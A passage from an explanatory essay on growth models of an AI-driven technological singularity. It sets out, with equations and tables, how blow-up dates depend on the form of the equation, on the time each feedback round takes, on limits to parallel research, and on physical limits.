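Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Physicists often treat a singularity as a sign of where a model must break down, and Ord reads t* the same way, as a date before which something missing from the equation must take over. Exponential models have the same limitation, since growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Even if an accelerating curve fits for only a few years, technology may advance enormously in that time.

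In the standard equation, technology never levels off by itself, because a power of A never falls to zero, however steeply ideas get harder to find. Ord notes that this is a by-product of using power laws. The lack of a plateau is therefore an assumption of these models, not a finding. Chan and colleagues make the related point that returns to research above 1 accelerate progress only while they stay above 1.

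The last stretch before t* matters little in practice. By the formula t* = 1 / (x g₀) with x at 0.5, the singularity is 6.7 years away when growth is 30% a year and eight months away when growth is 300% a year. The practical implication of the singularity that Davidson and colleagues simulate within six years is that growth becomes extraordinarily fast before then, if their equations hold for that long.

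Even if the equations held to the end, the date when growth became infinite would be very uncertain. Li and colleagues illustrate this for software research on fixed hardware, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Their distribution for r_S has 90% of its probability between 0.73 and 2.09, with a 74% chance that r_S is above 1. In the cases where r_S is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, but 15% of these cases take more than five years. The average wait in these cases is infinite, because r_S may be only just above 1.

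Some quantities can become infinite without anything strange happening. Suppose an AI system makes ten errors per thousand hours of work, and that number falls by one each month. The average time between errors rises from 100 hours to 1,000 after nine months and becomes infinite after ten, when the system stops making errors. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is roughly this type of measure. Economic output is not, since infinite output would require infinitely many goods and services.

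### Accelerating for ever without a date

The blow-up date also depends on the mathematical form of the equation. If dA/dt = f(A), the time technology takes to go from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

When f(A) is A^(1+x), this integral is finite for every positive x, so all faster-than-exponential growth has a blow-up date. Now take f(A) = c × A log A, where c is a constant. The time needed to reach a level A is

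t = (log log A − log log A₀) / c

which rises extremely slowly with A but has no upper limit, so there is no blow-up date. The growth rate, c × log A, itself grows exponentially at the rate c.

The table compares the two forms. Both paths start with growth of 2% a year, and the growth rate at first rises by a hundredth of its value each year, from 2% to about 2.02% in the first year.

| Years from the start | Growth rate if dA/dt is proportional to A^1.5 | Growth rate if dA/dt is proportional to A log A |
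|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 4% | 3.3% |
| 90 | 20% | 4.9% |
| 100 | Infinite | 5.4% |
| 200 | – | 15% |

Such paths can stay close together for decades, so returns measured over a limited range can neither establish nor rule out a singularity, as Ord argues.

Ord considers the form A log A possible but fragile, because growth could easily leave this narrow range if ideas get harder to find. Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, thought this form more plausible than a power of A above 1. According to Ord, Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

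### The time each round takes

A more general objection is that feedback takes time. The standard equations assume that an improvement in technology adds to research immediately. In practice, somebody has to test the improvement, train a new AI system or build a new chip, and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one feedback cycle the "generation time", by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

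Let T_n be the time the nth round takes and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. Ord proves that A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

If the times the rounds take add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite. If the times have a finite total, infinitely many rounds fit in before the date when that total runs out, and A passes every level by then, provided the gains add up to infinity. Any fixed minimum time per round therefore rules out a singularity. For example, if every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and A is finite at the end of the year however large the gains.

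Two of Ord's sequences show that whether growth becomes infinite in finite time has little to do with its speed. In both, A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year.

In one sequence, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The first four rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and raise A from 1 to 2, then to 8, then to 2,048 and then to a number with 620 digits. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period (about 12,000 in ten years), and A never becomes infinite.

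In the other sequence, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. After 63 years, A is still only about 100. But the times add up to 100.6 years while the gains have no finite total, so A becomes infinite during year 101. For most of a century, A grows vastly more slowly in this sequence than in the one that has no singularity.

The effect of a minimum time per round depends on how short that minimum is. Suppose each round doubles A, the first takes 26 weeks, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum, the rounds take 260 weeks in total, so A becomes infinite after five years. The table shows what happens by then if the rounds stop getting shorter once they reach a minimum.

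| Shortest possible round | Doublings in five years | Increase in A |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks (no shortening) | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| 13 weeks | 16 | 66,000-fold |
| 2 weeks | 34 | 17-billion-fold |
| No minimum | No limit | Infinite |

A minimum of two weeks removes the singularity, but progress still wouldn't be slow by ordinary standards. A minimum of 13 weeks, about the length of a large training run today, makes a much bigger difference.

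Developers may be able to shorten this wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, or by training more efficiently, so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues mention both methods but consider it unclear how far either can go. Ord notes that some loops already take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around it, but expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Other steps are far slower, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to develop. It seems very unlikely that the time needed for all the important steps could shrink towards zero.

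Li and colleagues put a fixed delay D into the idea production function. Research on fixed hardware then depends on the technology already in use, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on the latest technology:

dA/dt = A(t)^(1−β) × A(t − D)^λ

Substituting B = A^β turns this into

dB/dt = β × B(t − D)^r

During any period of length D, the right-hand side contains only values from the period before. These are finite, so B stays finite too, and the same reasoning applies to each later period. B therefore never becomes infinite in finite time, whatever the value of r.

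r = 1 still separates accelerating growth from slowing growth. If r is above 1, log A is eventually multiplied by r over each delay D. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the ratio of Chan and colleagues' λ to their β, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. Each doubling squares A, for example from a million to a trillion. The proof does not cover systems in which some other feedback works instantly.

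### A limit on working in parallel

The delayed equation can produce such growth because far more research is done in each three-month period than in the last. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions whether so much research can be done in that time.

In the standard equation, enough researchers can achieve any speed of progress. Suppose 100 engineers would need ten years to double the productivity of a robot factory. At λ = 0.75, the equation implies that about 4 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes. Trammell uses a factory of this kind to show why that is implausible. Engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and no number of people with today's tools could do that in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would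 help, because many engineers could then run tests at once.

Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. Another example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing. If P is the amount of research that current tools can divide and recombine, effective research input is the smaller of R and P.

This ceiling is different from a λ below 1. With λ below 1, doubling the staff always speeds up research by the same factor, whether the staff grows from 100 to 200 or from 2 billion to 4 billion. Under a ceiling, once there are enough researchers, adding more does nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers rather than of ways to coordinate them, so we can't learn much from past data about where the ceiling is.

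In Trammell's analysis, growth after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research input, the conventional result holds. If it rises more slowly, but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but will not make growth keep accelerating.

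To put numbers on these cases, suppose research input rises in proportion to A^k and the ceiling in proportion to A^p. Once the ceiling is the tighter limit, p replaces k in the exponent x = kλ − β. The table is for fully automated software research on fixed hardware, where k is 1, with λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and technology growing by 20% a year when the ceiling starts to bind.

| How fast the ceiling rises | p | x | Path of growth |
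|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as research input | 1 | 0.25 | Infinite after 20 years |
| More slowly | 0.8 | 0.1 | Infinite after 50 years |
| Just fast enough for exponential growth | 0.67 | 0 | Steady at 20% |
| More slowly still | 0.5 | −0.125 | Halves within 40 years |

Trammell argues that AI research couldn't avoid a ceiling by running every possible experiment at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store. Within a single experiment, many calculations also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

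Machines have advantages over human researchers because new copies of an AI system start with everything the original knows, don't need years of training, and can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects these advantages to raise the ceiling a great deal when machines replace human researchers, but only once. Automation could also help without adding researchers, for instance if AI systems developed much better judgement about which experiments to run. They might eventually think more diversely than people do, though copies of today's models tend to share the same biases.

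Some ceiling almost certainly exists at any moment, but it is much less clear whether it would bind, because automated researchers could also work on raising it. Nobody has measured p. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much better coordination tools raise that number.

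A larger group would also use up the easy improvements sooner, which could look like a ceiling. Timing how long each group takes to reach the same milestone would avoid this problem, because every group would face equally hard ideas. Each doubling of the group would cut the time by the same percentage under the standard equation, but the time would stop falling if there were a ceiling. Even a clear result might not apply to frontier research, where experiments are much larger and slower.

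### What remains of the threshold

A minimum time per round rules out a blow-up date but is compatible with growth that accelerates for ever. A slowly rising ceiling on parallel work is the more serious problem for the threshold, because it can stop the acceleration itself. With both kinds of limit, the condition for lasting acceleration is

r × (the smaller of k and p) > 1

A gain of r × k above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. For software research on fixed hardware, an explosion would require p to be above 0.93 if r_S is 1.07, or above 0.53 if r_S is 1.89. Evidence that r_S is below 1 would count against an explosion as much as before, but evidence that it is above 1 would be less conclusive than the standard model implies.

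In the path Ord finds plausible, acceleration is temporary. Technology first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, if each round still improves technology by about the same percentage. Growth later slows as technology approaches its limits. How high the rate climbs depends on how much time automation can remove from each round, which the loop gain does not measure.

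### Saving, incentives and physical limits

Growth could also fall short of the models if people invested less. But a saving rate that is lower but steady only delays an explosion, and Trammell and Korinek's result on saving suggests that a fully automated economy would keep accelerating.

The same is true of the share of resources that goes to research. Li and colleagues calculate what happens if AI companies move some of their automated workforce from improving AI to other uses, such as safety. Permanently moving half of it makes the wait for the singularity 2^λ times as long, or 1.7 times if λ is 0.75. Preventing the singularity requires the share left for improving AI to keep shrinking as technology advances. At r = 1.386, growth becomes merely exponential if companies have moved 47% of the workforce by the time AI is ten times as capable as at the start, and 85% by the time it is a thousand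 times as capable. A loss of interest among investors would have to be about as drastic and persistent to prevent the singularity.

Research could still attract investors if better products replaced each new one almost immediately, because each innovation would be worth less but there would be more of them. Suppose an innovation earns $10 million a year, the interest rate is 5%, and rivals replace it at a rate of 10% a year. It is worth 10 / (0.05 + 0.10), or $67 million. If rivals replace it ten times as fast, it is worth only 10 / (0.05 + 1), or $9.5 million, but there are ten times as many innovations. The total reward for research in that line of business rises from $6.7 million a year (0.10 × $67 million) to $9.5 million, or stays at $6.7 million if the interest rate also rises tenfold.

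Instant copying would be worse, because it would eliminate the profits. But a company that uses AI improvements in its own research benefits from them without selling anything. Trammell adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not leave to start a competitor, and that some growth models suggest this would greatly speed up technological development.

Physical limits rule out infinite output. Progress might stop well before reaching them, for example when silicon chips or neural networks can't be improved further. Expanding into space would not help for long, because the volume reachable at a constant speed grows only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential.

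The limits still leave open how fast growth could become on the way. Ord suggests modelling them by subtracting a term that starts small and ends up cancelling all progress:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)² / K

Technology then levels off where f(A) = K. If f(A) is proportional to A^1.5 and growth starts at 2% a year, the growth rate rises until technology reaches about 40% of its final level. The growth rate peaks at about 3% a year if the final level is ten times the starting level, 9% if it is a hundred times, and 30% if it is a thousand times.
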